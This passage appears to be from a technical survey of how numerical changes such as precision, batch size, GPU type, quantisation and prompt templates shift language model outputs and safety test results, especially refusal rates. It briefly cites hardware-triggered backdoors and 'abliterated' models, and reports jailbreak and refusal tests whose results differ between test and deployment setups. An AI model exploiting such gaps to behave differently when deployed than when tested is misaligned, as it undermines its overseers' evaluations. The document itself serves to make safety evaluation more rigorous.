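Same-rate transfer concerns how often a behaviour occurs. Suppose the model samples its answers, and let P be the distribution of complete answers to a prompt under K, and P′ the distribution under K′. Let A be the set of answers that show some behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between P and P′ in the probability of any set of answers, so it limits the change for A too. It is often hard to compute, but another measure of distance, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, limits it in turn:

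$$|P(A) - P'(A)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P, P') \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P')}$$

The KL divergence is the average of ln(P/P′) over answers drawn from P. It is zero if the two distributions are the same. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so ln(P/P′) is a sum over tokens, and the divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the average divergences at each token. A tester can therefore measure the average divergence per token and multiply it by the length of the answer.

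If an answer has 500 tokens and the divergence is 0.001 per token, the total divergence is 0.5. The limit on how much the behaviour's frequency can change is the square root of half that total, which is 0.5, or 50 percentage points. That is too loose to be a useful guarantee. At 0.000001 per token, the total is 0.0005 and the limit falls to 1.6 points. Because of the square root, a limit ten times as tight requires a divergence a hundred times as small. Guaranteeing a change of at most one point over 500 tokens requires a divergence of at most 0.0000004 per token.

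The inequality does not help with greedy decoding, which gives each prompt only one answer, so a single flipped token makes the divergence infinite. This case requires the logit-gap condition instead.

### The sum with measured divergences

Yang and colleagues measured the divergence per token for several changes to Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The last column applies the inequality to 500 tokens.

| Change | Divergence per token | Largest possible change in a rate |
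|---|---|---|
| Batch of 1 instead of 8, in FP32 | 0.000000000058 | 0.01 points |
| Batch of 1 instead of 8, in FP16 | 0.000018 | 6.7 points |
| Batch of 1 instead of 8, in BF16 | 0.0011 | 52 points |
| Another attention routine, in BF16 | 0.039 | no limit |
| 8-bit weights, GPTQ | 0.00045 | 34 points |
| 8-bit weights, plain rounding | 0.0018 | 67 points |
| 4-bit weights, AWQ | 0.10 | no limit |
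| 4-bit weights, GPTQ | 0.14 | no limit |

"No limit" means the formula gives more than 100 points. Only the FP32 row would satisfy a tester who needs to know a refusal rate to within a point or two. The calculation is also approximate, because the formula applies to text the model writes under K, but these measurements used Wikipedia text.

For small errors, the divergence grows with the square of the error. BF16's rounding steps are 8 times as large as FP16's, so its divergence should be about 64 times as large. The measured ratio in the batch rows is 61.

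On this measure, changing the batch size in BF16 shifted the model more than twice as much as replacing its weights with GPTQ's 8-bit versions and computing in FP16. The size of the shift therefore can't justify requiring a new evaluation for 8-bit weights while accepting BF16 results at any batch size. There is still a reason to treat them differently, because batch effects change with the other requests in the batch and may partly cancel out over many answers, while a quantised weight has the same error every time.

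Larger models don't clearly avoid the problem. In *INT v.s. FP*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) quantised both weights and activations in 12 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report a divergence per token of 0.00008 for the best 8-bit format, 0.0037 for the best 4-bit format and 0.012 for the worst.

These figures are probably too low to put into the formula. The best 4-bit format raised the model's average prediction loss by 0.106 per token on the same text, nearly 30 times the stated divergence. The two quantities need not be equal, but they are usually close for text that the model predicts well. In Yang and colleagues' AWQ model, they were 0.089 and 0.101. Chen and colleagues calculated the divergence over the 25 most likely tokens. If they averaged over those tokens instead of summing, that would explain most of the gap. The published divergence for the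 best 8-bit format gives a limit of 14 points over 500 tokens, and multiplying that divergence by 25 raises the limit to 72 points. This correction would not change the ranking of the formats.

Rounding can also distort the measurement of such small divergences, because the usual formula adds large terms that nearly cancel. A true KL divergence is never negative, but Yang and colleagues found that PyTorch's standard function, run in FP16, returned a negative number for the FP16 batch comparison. For the GPTQ 8-bit model, the function returned exactly zero under one setting, which a tester could easily mistake for proof that quantisation had changed nothing. Calculating the divergence in FP32 brought the error below 0.1% when they compared 16-bit runs.

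The rate won't necessarily change just because the limit is too loose to be useful. The limit covers the worst case, in which every rounding error pushes towards or away from the same behaviour, and there is usually no reason to expect that. But without a useful limit from theory, the tester has to measure the rate under K′.

### Rare behaviours

A limit in percentage points is a poor safeguard against something that should almost never happen. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of 10,000 answers, a limit of 1.6 points would allow the rate to rise to about 1.6%, roughly 160 times as high.

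The square-root formula is in fact too pessimistic for rare events, but the exact calculation is not reassuring either. Suppose K and K′ differ only at the first token of the answer, where the probability of "Sure" instead of a refusal rises from 1 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000. The divergence at that token is

$$0.0001 \ln\frac{0.0001}{0.0008} + 0.9999 \ln\frac{0.9999}{0.9992} \approx 0.00049$$

Spread over 500 tokens, that divergence is just under 0.000001 per token, the level that limited changes in common behaviours to at most 1.6 percentage points. Yet it allows the model to comply up to about eight times as often. At the level measured for the FP16 batch change, the same calculation allows a 95-fold rise in compliance, to nearly 1 in 100.

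The divergence is an average over what the model does under K, so an answer that it hardly ever gives under K carries hardly any weight. Protecting rare behaviours requires a condition on every token, including the unlikely ones. Suppose that moving to K′ changes no token's log-probability by more than δ, whatever text came before. The probability of any answer of n tokens then changes by a factor of at most e^{nδ}. Adding up all the answers in A gives

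$$P'(A) \le e^{n\delta}\, P(A)$$

With δ = 0.001 and 500 tokens, the factor is e^0.5, or 1.65. The same factor applies however rare the behaviour is, so a rate of 1 in 10,000 can rise to at most 1.65 in 10,000, and a rate of 1 in a million to at most 1.65 in a million. The guarantee weakens as outputs get longer, and over 5,000 tokens, which is not unusual for a reasoning model, the factor is 148.

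Real systems are far from meeting this condition. In the example from Yuan and colleagues, the log-probability of "know" fell by 0.065, which is 65 times the allowed change. More measurements come from reinforcement learning, where developers often generate answers with one program and train on them with another. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two programs load the same weights but give the same token different probabilities.

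*Relax* (2026), which describes a training system of this kind, reports log-probability differences for Qwen3-4B of 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16. These are presumably averages, while the condition concerns the largest difference, so even FP16 fails it. If they were the largest differences, a rare behaviour could become about 450 times as common over 500 tokens in BF16 and 2.2 times as common in FP16.

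Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that two programs gave to whole answers from a small reasoning model. As the theory predicts, the mismatch in BF16 grew with the length of the answer. In FP16 the mismatch was about 24 times smaller.

Fu and colleagues found that probabilities near zero barely move, which is true in percentage points. But the logits of unlikely tokens varied as much as those of other tokens, and a logit shift of 0.125 makes a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about 13% more likely. This relative change matters when a dangerous output starts with an unlikely token.

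Sampling settings can break the condition. If the program excludes unlikely tokens, a token just below the cut-off has a probability of zero. Under K′, a tiny shift can move it above the cut-off and make its probability positive, and no finite factor can bound that increase.

These are still upper limits. If the errors at successive tokens had random signs, most would cancel. With 500 independent errors of 0.001, the typical total would be about 0.02, which changes an answer's probability by about 2%. But a tester can't assume independence, especially for quantised weights, whose errors are fixed. Testing a sample of texts also can't establish the largest shift over all possible texts.

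### Proofs that cover every input

Testing can't establish worst-case transfer, but for small networks a formal proof can cover a whole region of inputs. Programs called verifiers search for such proofs. A typical verifier takes an image classifier and one image, and tries to prove that changing each pixel by up to a fixed amount never changes the label.

Let f(x) be the margin for an image x, the score of the correct label minus the highest other score. The proof shows that f(x) is positive throughout the region. But f(x) is the margin in exact arithmetic, and the program that runs computes a rounded version, r(x). If rounding can move the margin by up to E, r(x) can fall almost to −E even when f(x) > 0. To guarantee that r(x) > 0, the proof would have to show that f(x) > E, which is the logit-gap condition again with E = 2ε.

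Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, proved that the gap matters for practically any classifier. Some images are robust and others aren't. As a robust image is gradually changed into one that isn't, the smallest margin in the region around it varies continuously, so for any positive E, some image in between has a smallest margin that is positive but less than E. A verifier working in exact arithmetic would certify that image, but rounding could then change the label of one of its neighbours.

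They also found such cases in practice. They darkened images until a verifier called MIPVerify only just certified them, then searched nearby for an image that the running network got wrong. They tried 32 images from each of two standard collections on five implementations of the same network, and succeeded in 82 of 320 attempts. With small colour photographs, they succeeded for 25 of the 32 when the GPU used a fast convolution method called Winograd, but for only 6 when the same GPU used a different routine.

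Jia and Rinard argue that leaving a fixed amount of slack, for example by verifying pixel changes of up to 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, cannot guarantee robustness for every network. The verifier also computes in floating point, with no proven limit on its error, and networks can have scores on any scale.

Some verifiers also merge consecutive layers to save time, multiplying their weight matrices together in advance. This has the same weakness as constant folding, because the deployed program never computes the merged weights and so rounds at different points.

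### Exact arithmetic and the program that runs

Better arithmetic in the verifier would not solve the problem. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness, where every certificate is true of the exact network, from practical soundness, where every certificate is true of the network as deployed. Many verifiers achieve theoretical soundness with interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit and rounds the limits outwards after every step. This guarantees that the exact result lies between the limits, but the deployed network's result may still fall outside them.

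Adding 1 and three copies of 0.003 in BF16 shows why. A verifier that adds the small numbers first gets about 0.009, then adds 1 and gets an interval from 1.0078 to 1.0156, which contains the exact answer, 1.009. But a program that starts from 1 and adds the small numbers one at a time loses each of them to rounding and returns 1, which is outside the interval.

Szász and colleagues proved that this problem can arise in every floating-point format. If the deployed program may add numbers in any order, there is a sum and an order of evaluation for which the verifier's interval misses a possible result. They also proved that the interval does contain the deployed result if the program always uses one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rule. None of the eight verifiers they tested was practically sound, and all eight wrongly certified small image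 classifiers that failed at a precision other than the verifier's own.

Rounding can break even simple properties of a function. In exact arithmetic, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that its 32-bit version sometimes does. The paper examines tools that verify the program code, including its floating-point operations, instead of an idealised network.

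People can also use rounding differences deliberately to build models that behave differently depending on the chip or the precision, as Szász and colleagues and *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) have shown.

### What a sound proof would need

A proof about the deployed network must account for the format of every stored and intermediate value, the rounding rule, the algorithm inside each kernel and the order of every sum. If the order depends on traffic or on how the chip schedules its work, the proof must cover every order that can occur. Szász and colleagues therefore treat the deployed output for one input as a set of possible results, all of which must be safe. The proof must also handle ties, since rounding can turn a small negative margin into exactly zero.

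Covering every order of summation takes a lot of computation. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding the order that gives the smallest or largest sum is NP-hard, which would mean that no known method is fast enough for large sums in general. They proved that sorting the numbers from largest to smallest doesn't always give the smallest sum. They expect practical verifiers will have to assume a great deal about the deployment, preferably that it always computes in the same order.

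A proof could instead allow for a maximum error, E, provided that the error can never exceed E. *TAO* (2025), a scheme for checking neural network computations run by someone else, combines guaranteed error limits for each operation with tighter limits based on the errors seen in practice. The tighter limits help detect wrong results, but only the guaranteed ones could support a proof.

Jia and Rinard consider three other remedies. A verifier could compute in exact fractions, but the result would hold only if the deployed network did too, and they knew of no deep learning library that supported this. The verifier could instead round every bound in the safe direction, but the proof would depend on the implementation, and switching to Winograd convolution or BF16 could invalidate it. Finally, developers could design the network so that every weight and intermediate value is a multiple of a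 fixed step. If the steps are large enough compared with the possible error, rounding each result to the nearest allowed value removes the error, and the order of addition no longer matters.

That last remedy is a far stricter form of quantisation than language models normally use. A typical 4-bit model rounds only its weights to a grid and still adds in floating point, so it gains none of this protection. The networks in these experiments are also tiny, with two convolutional layers and about a hundred neurons in a later layer. Safety claims about language models rest on tests, so the practical question is how much their measured behaviour changes when the numerics change.

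## Experiments that change the hardware and keep the weights

Yuan and colleagues gave four models the same questions on different machines and compared the scores. The models had 7 or 8 billion parameters each. Two were reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, and two were ordinary chat models. The questions came from AIME'24 (30 competition mathematics problems), MATH500 (500 mathematics problems) and the easy, medium and hard parts of LiveCodeBench, a programming test.

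Each model answered every question under 12 configurations, which varied the GPU type (NVIDIA A100 or L40S), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32). Decoding was greedy, so all 12 scores would have been equal in exact arithmetic. The table gives their standard deviation in percentage points, in the order BF16 / FP16 / FP32.

| Test | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) |
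|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME'24 | 9.15 / 5.74 / 0 | 4.60 / 6.00 / 0 | 1.71 / 0 / 0 | 1.92 / 1.30 / 0 |
| MATH500 | 1.04 / 1.12 / 0.12 | 1.59 / 0.73 / 0.23 | 0.83 / 0.36 / 0 | 0.94 / 0.34 / 0.13 |
| Code, easy | 1.67 / 1.28 / 0.37 | 2.31 / 1.92 / 0.29 | 0.79 / 0.48 / 0 | 1.00 / 0.67 / 0.25 |
| Code, medium | 2.28 / 2.21 / 0.44 | 2.08 / 1.84 / 0.78 | 1.44 / 0.24 / 0 | 0.70 / 0.48 / 0.44 |
| Code, hard | 1.19 / 1.98 / 0.42 | 2.15 / 1.90 / 0.53 | 0.40 / 0 / 0 | 0.65 / 0 / 0 |

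The 9.15 in the first row is the study's best-known result. AIME'24 has only 30 questions, so each answer changes the score by 3.3 points, and a difference of 9.15 points is less than three answers. On the A100s alone, the model solved between 11 and 16 of the 30 problems in BF16, depending on the batch size and the number of chips. In FP32, it solved 13 under all 12 configurations.

Still, 9.15 points is a large standard deviation for a 30-question test. If a model randomly sampled each answer, with a fixed chance of getting each question right, the standard deviation of its score across runs would be at most 9.1 points. A single greedy score in BF16 was therefore no more repeatable than a single score from random sampling, although greedy decoding is supposed to remove the randomness.

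FP16 reduced variation in the chat models' output much more than in the reasoning models'. The reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens, against 2,048 for the chat models, so rounding could change a token at far more points. Their answers also varied in length. On AIME'24 in BF16, the length of the first model's answer to the same question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens across the configurations, compared with 211 for the Qwen chat model.

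Nearly all of the first model's BF16 answers on MATH500 diverged somewhere, but the standard deviation of its score was only about one point. Few answers diverged in FP32, though the paper gives the share as 2.2% in its main text and 5.8% in its appendix.

To find out which part of the configuration mattered most, Yuan and colleagues also measured how much the probability of the chosen token varied before the answers diverged. For the first model on MATH500, the standard deviation in BF16 was about 0.39 percentage points on A100s and 0.36 on L40S chips, and about a seventh of that in FP16. Larger batches slightly reduced the variation. Using four chips instead of two usually increased it on L40S chips but often reduced it on A100s. None of these differences produced a clear pattern in the accuracy scores, so a tester can't use these results to rank configurations by risk.

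### Whether the averages moved

A single greedy run can't show whether the model's typical behaviour has changed or the output is just a different draw of the same behaviour. To tell these apart, Yuan and colleagues sampled answers repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, with 16 and then 64 runs on AIME'24 and 4 on MATH500. They ran this experiment only on A100s, under six combinations of batch size and number of chips, so it doesn't compare different types of chip.

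The first model's average BF16 score on AIME'24 had a standard deviation across the six configurations of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 points with 64. Sampling error alone could produce standard deviations of up to 2.3 and 1.1 points, respectively. Averaged over the four models, the BF16 standard deviation fell from 1.1 to 0.5 points, roughly the halving expected from pure sampling error when the number of runs quadruples. If one configuration had really made the models better at mathematics, the difference would have remained with more runs.

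The number format made little difference either. Averaged over the six configurations with 64 runs, the first model scored 54.4% in FP32, 54.5% in FP16 and 54.9% in BF16. The other reasoning model scored 1.2 points lower in BF16 than in FP32 on AIME'24, but 1.0 points higher on MATH500. It is hard to tell whether these differences exceed sampling error, because the runs seem to have shared random seeds (the Qwen chat model scored exactly 11.46% in all six FP32 configurations). But they go in opposite directions, so they are poor evidence that BF16 lowers scores.

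Greedy decoding in FP32 gave the first model 43.3% every time, 11 points below its sampled average in the same format. The sampling temperature may explain part of that gap. Even so, a tester who ran each question once with greedy decoding in FP32 would get the same score on every machine but would not learn how often the model succeeds when users sample from it.

### How other people's requests change an answer

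In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 essay from Thinking Machines, Horace He argues that the unpredictable order in which a GPU's cores finish their work, and so add numbers, is not the main cause of these differences. That explanation is common, and he quotes a version of it from Yuan and colleagues. The kernels that a language model normally uses to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. When he multiplied the same two BF16 matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, he got exactly the same bits each time.

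Horace He multiplied one row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row as the first in a batch of 2,048. The answers for that row differed by as much as 1,669, in sums whose individual terms ran to about a million. A single row doesn't provide enough work for all the cores, so the kernel may divide each sum among several of them. With 2,048 rows, each core can compute whole sums by itself. Each method gives the same result every time, but the two add the numbers in different orders.

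An inference server can therefore be deterministic and still look random to its users. It would return the same answers if it received exactly the same set of requests and processed them in the same way, but no user controls what the others send. A tester who sends a prompt twice to an idle server will probably see identical text and may wrongly conclude that the deployed system is repeatable.

He also asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, with a limit of 1,000 tokens. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City", which are both true. With kernels that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

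Results also vary between chips. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven FP32 matrix multiplications on an A100, an L40S and an H100, using NVIDIA's standard library. None of the seven gave identical bits on all three chips. Where two chips disagreed, 88 to 99% of the output numbers differed, but by no more than about five millionths of the output's scale, which is rarely enough to change a token.

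Some programs choose their kernels by timing several candidates on the local chip and keeping the fastest. Cooper and colleagues ran this search for nine typical multiplications, and it chose the same kernel on all three chips for only three of them. Repeating the search on the same chip changed the choice for one of the nine, because some candidates were almost equally fast. Two servers with identical hardware and software could therefore round differently.

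### Changed text and changed answers

*Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared BF16 with FP16 on the same chip. Repeated runs in either format gave identical text, so any difference came from the format. The paper tested six models with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics and programming problems. Between 49% and 100% of the answers differed between the two formats, depending on the model and the test.

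Their most detailed analysis covers 100 mathematics problems given to TinyLlama, the smallest model. Its answers differed between the two formats on 59 of them. At the point where the answers diverged, the top two logits were typically almost equal, and in 30 cases they were exactly tied in BF16. The two answers differed in length in 24 cases, once by 236 tokens.

The effect of these changes depended on the task. Qwen2.5-3B produced identical text in both formats for only 26.2% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, but its two programs either both passed or both failed on 97.6%. The model solves about half of these problems, so the agreement isn't just the result of failing everything. On the mathematics problems, the same model's answers changed between right and wrong on 19%. Many different programs can pass the same tests, while one arithmetic error can make a final answer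 wrong.

The average score can shift by at most the share of results that changed, and usually shifts much less because changes in opposite directions cancel.

*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in two diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. The table shows results for one of the models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The last column is the share of questions the model got right under one setting and wrong under another, averaged over all pairs of settings.

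| Questions | What changed | Standard deviation of the average score | Questions with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | Number format | 0.06 points | 0.94% |
| PIQA | GPU | 0.12 points | 0.49% |
| WinoGrande | Number format | 0.14 points | 1.00% |
| WinoGrande | GPU | 0.00 points | 0.63% |

In the last row, the gains and losses cancelled exactly. The average also doesn't show when a model swaps one wrong answer for another. On a science question about regions with winds from the sea, the model chose frequent hurricanes in an 8-bit format and cold temperatures in both 16-bit formats, but the right answer was heavier rainfall.

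Fang and colleagues report much larger effects, of 12 to 15%, for what they call batch size, which appears to mean the number of random samples that the model processes together when it scores an answer. Changing it may change the random draws as well as the rounding, so those figures aren't comparable with the ones for GPUs and number formats. They also found that programming tasks were more sensitive than multiple-choice questions.

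Fu and colleagues found that token probabilities varied by similar amounts in all four of their models and on every chip. They suggest that some models have less stable benchmark scores than others because of differences in the length of their answers and in how often their top tokens have nearly equal probabilities. A developer might therefore be able to estimate a model's sensitivity from the token probabilities in a single run, which would be much less work than repeating the evaluation on every machine. However, Fu and colleagues measured probabilities and did not test whether such an estimate predicts changes in scores.

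### The gap between training and inference programs

The mismatch Qi and colleagues measured between training and inference programs can also affect the weights. In reinforcement learning, the training program adjusts the weights to make rewarded answers more likely, and the method assumes that both programs assign those answers the same probabilities.

Thinking Machines measured the KL divergence between the training and serving programs while training an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model on mathematics problems. With a standard correction for the mismatch, it stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. Yang and colleagues measured a similar 0.0011 per token when they changed the batch size in BF16, although they used different models and texts. Switching from the training program to the serving program may therefore affect a single answer no more than a change in batch size caused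 by traffic.

During training, however, each update starts from the weights the last one produced, so errors can build up. Without the correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through the run, and the divergence rose sharply around the same time. That timing alone doesn't show that the divergence caused the collapse, because a failing model could also make the two programs disagree more. A third run provides better evidence. In it, Thinking Machines made the programs match bit for bit, left out the correction, and saw no collapse.

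This changes what the model learns, and the effect remains in the final weights wherever they run. Scores recorded inside the training program come from slightly different probabilities than the serving program computes, which is a reason to evaluate the finished model through the program that will serve it.

### Templates that pass for numerical effects

The largest difference in a safety score came from an experiment that changed more than the numerics. Banterhearts' *Cross-Backend Safety Consistency* (2026), a technical report from an independent research project, tested three small models on four backends, each a combination of an inference program and a weight format. Two backends used Ollama, a program for running models on personal computers, one with 4-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights. The other two used the server programs vLLM and TGI, both with FP16 weights. Each model received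 468 safety prompts and 400 knowledge questions per backend, at temperature zero and on the same laptop GPU.

The smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, had these average safety scores, where higher is safer:

| Backend | Safety score |
|---|---|
| Ollama, 4-bit | 85.8% |
| Ollama, 8-bit | 87.6% |
| vLLM, FP16 | 62.8% |
| TGI, FP16 | 62.5% |

On jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a model into complying, one of the three models refused at least 92.5% of the time under Ollama and 50% under the other two programs. The gaps for the other two models were between 3 and 7 percentage points.

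The number of bits is unlikely to explain why the 4-bit model in the first row appears 23 points safer than the 16-bit model in the third, because the two Ollama versions differ by less than 2 points. Banterhearts attributes the drop mainly to the prompt template. Ollama reads the template from the model's GGUF file, while vLLM and TGI build the prompt from a separate configuration file, so the model may have received the same request with different formatting.

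Several results fit this explanation. Answers from Ollama and the server programs shared only 20 to 28% of their tokens, compared with 67 to 74% for two backends of the same kind. Llama 3.2 1B's scores on knowledge questions varied by only 4 points, and a different template could plausibly disrupt learned refusals without affecting general knowledge. The report still calls the explanation "supported but not proven", because the program, the weight format and the template all changed together. Sending identical token sequences to every backend would remove the template as a variable.

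The report also found that none of its 18 comparisons between backends met its standard for equivalence, which required showing that the difference was within 3 points either way. This is only weak evidence that the backends differ, because the test was imprecise. With 468 prompts and a score near 63%, the usual calculation for such a test gives an uncertainty of about 5 points either way in the difference between two backends, so vLLM and TGI would have failed even if their averages had been identical. Comparing the two backends' answers to each prompt would have been a more sensitive test.

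Cooper and colleagues nearly mistook an effect of the prompt template for a hardware effect. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into the system prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different date from others, and up to 37.6% of the answers diverged on prompts that would otherwise have shown no difference between chips. They used a fixed date for their final results. Yuan and colleagues' programming prompts for Llama 3.1 also contain a fixed date, 26 July 2024, so their comparison doesn't have this flaw.

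Before blaming the hardware for a change in refusals, a tester should save the exact tokens that reached the model on each system and check that they match.

### Refusal when only the numerics change

Comparing vLLM with TGI comes closer to isolating the effect of numerical differences, since both used FP16 weights and the same chip. Across the three models, Banterhearts' automatic scorer gave the same safety verdict on 95.7% of 1,404 pairs of answers. About 60 pairs got different verdicts, but Llama 3.2 1B's average moved by only 0.3 points. Small differences in the templates could still account for some of the changes.

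*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested how batching affects refusals. In the first of its four studies, three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters answered the same prompts in batches of different sizes, with greedy decoding. An automatic scorer's verdict changed on 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the knowledge and reasoning tests. The higher rate on the safety tests seemed to suggest that refusals were especially fragile.

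Most of those changes were scoring errors. Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers and judged that only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. In the others, the model had typically refused both times in different words, but the scorer had marked only one answer as a refusal. The corrected rate was about 0.16%. This figure is approximate because one person made the judgements. Even so, the average safety score can't have moved by more than the share of results that changed.

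A second study covered 15 models and found that safety results did not generally change more often than other results. Between zero and 2.39% of safety results changed, depending on the model, before any manual correction. Models whose wording changed more between batches also tended to have more changes in their safety verdicts, with a correlation of 0.91. A developer could use the number of changed texts as a simple warning sign, since counting them doesn't require judging what counts as a refusal.

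The changes did not consistently go in one direction. Across the 15 models, 159 results went from compliance to refusal and 81 went the other way. In a third study, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were towards unsafe answers. Kadadekar could confirm that the requests had shared a batch in only 22% of cases, and the study could detect only average shifts of at least 4.7 points. This result justifies repeating the experiment with more prompts, but it doesn't establish that mixing requests in a batch makes a model less safe.

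In the fourth study, Kadadekar tested whether rounding was the cause by taking 55 cases in which the score had changed and rerunning them on an H100. With vLLM's normal kernels, 22 verdicts changed. With kernels that keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, no verdicts or text changed. The order of addition is therefore a convincing explanation, at least for these cases.

Evidence from larger models is sparse. *Speculative Decoding at Temperature Zero* (2026) tests a 4-bit Llama model with 70 billion parameters. In speculative decoding, a small model proposes several tokens and the large model checks them together. With greedy decoding and exact arithmetic, the number of proposed tokens wouldn't affect the text, but it changes how many tokens the large model processes at once, which may change the rounding. Varying the number from 1 to 12 changed the safety score by at most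 0.36 points. The test didn't include a matching run of the large model on its own.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a higher figure, with 5.1% of refusal results for Llama 3.1 8B flipping when the random seed changed at temperature zero. Greedy decoding doesn't use the seed, so something else must have changed. The cause could be batching, or inconsistent judgments of borderline cases by the AI model that graded the answers. At a temperature of 1, the rate was 23.6%, so ordinary sampling changed far more refusals than the unidentified cause did at temperature zero.

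These experiments are weak evidence about the systems most people use. The Banterhearts report and Kadadekar's studies share models, types of test and a judge model, so they may not be independent. Most of the models are small, and nearly all the refusal results come from greedy decoding with short prompts. None of the refusal experiments compares one kind of GPU with another, and none measures dangerous capabilities or a tendency to deceive. They are also far too small to reveal much about rare failures.

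## Experiments on refusal before and after quantisation

Yang and colleagues found that rounding a model's weights to 4 bits shifted its token probabilities far more than changing the batch size did, so some refusals probably change too. But researchers disagree about whether the refusal rate falls, and their answers range from no loss to the loss of nearly every refusal.

The question whether quantisation changes refusal dates from 2024. Most studies that year used models such as Llama 2 7B, many relied on multiple-choice questions, and the results were mixed. Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues report in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (2025) that Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis found quantised models more resistant to complex jailbreaks.

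### Answers graded by people

Kharinaev and colleagues quantised Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with four methods, each at 4 bits, 2 bits or both. They count 24 settings in all. Their main safety results cover ten quantised versions, the two 16-bit originals and an "abliterated" Llama, altered to stop it refusing. The test consists of 1,067 English questions that GPT-4o had rated as likely to be refused.

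Five linguists graded the answers from four of the Llama versions, 4,268 answers in total. The remaining answers were ambiguous.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Safe | Unsafe | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | 90.6% | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| 4-bit, QUIK | 90.8% | 7.8% | 0.5% |
| 2-bit, QUIP# | 78.8% | 13.5% | 6.3% |
| 16-bit, abliterated | 58.7% | 37.0% | 1.5% |

The 4-bit version gave about four more unsafe answers than the original, which is well within sampling error. The share of safe answers fell by 12 percentage points in the 2-bit version, but nearly half of that drop came from nonsensical answers rather than harmful ones.

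A judge model, Gemma 2 27B, graded all the versions and agreed with the linguists 92% of the time. By its count, the originals gave safe answers to 93.1% (Llama) and 84.8% (Mistral) of the questions. Quantisation changed those figures as follows, in percentage points:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −3.6 | −1.7 |
| QUIK, 4-bit | +0.2 | −8.4 |
| QUIP#, 4-bit | −8.6 | −5.3 |
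| AQLM, 2-bit | −4.0 | −6.9 |
| QUIP#, 2-bit | −8.8 | −14.7 |

Sampling error could account for changes of up to about 2 points for Llama and 3 for Mistral. QUIK, which leaves some of the most influential weights unquantised, was the best 4-bit method for Llama and the worst for Mistral. Llama at 2 bits with AQLM was also safer than Llama at 4 bits with QUIP#. So a tester can't use the number of bits to predict the loss of safety, or assume that a method that did well on one model will do well on another.

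### Fifty-one versions of six models

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether a developer can skip refusal tests if a quantised model still does ordinary tasks well. Kadadekar tested 51 combinations of model and format, using Llama 3.2 1B and 3B, Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, phi-2 and Mistral 7B. The tests covered every model at several GGUF levels down to 2 bits and in 4-bit GPTQ, and all except phi-2 in 4-bit AWQ.

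Each version used greedy decoding to respond to 100 plainly harmful requests and 120 jailbreak prompts. Kadadekar counted refusals twice, once with a pattern matcher for about 15 typical phrasings and once with a judge model, Gemma 3 12B.

Refusal rates did not fall much in the GGUF versions. The largest change the judge found in any model, in either direction, was 2.6 points at 8 bits, 1.8 at 6 bits, and 2.7 at both 5 and 4 bits. At 3 bits, the largest change was an increase of 8.2 points. With 220 prompts per version, the test could miss a drop of a few points, but not a very large one.

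By contrast, all eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions refused less often. In seven of them, the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 points while scores on ordinary tasks held steady or rose. Kadadekar calls these "hidden-danger" cases, because a developer who checked only quality would have approved them. The other four, all Qwen models, also lost quality.

The figures of 12 to 68 points come from the pattern matcher. Banterhearts' *Technical Report 134 v3* (2026), which describes the underlying experiments, also gives the judge's count for the four smaller models. The last column shows the change in BERTScore, which measures how similar an answer is to a reference answer.

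| Version | Refusals, pattern matcher | Refusals, judge | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, AWQ | 93.6% → 31.8% | 100% → 62.6% | +8.3 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, GPTQ | 93.6% → 25.5% | 100% → 55.7% | +8.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, AWQ | 76.4% → 53.6% | 100% → 77.3% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPTQ | 76.4% → 55.5% | 100% → 78.2% | 0.0 |
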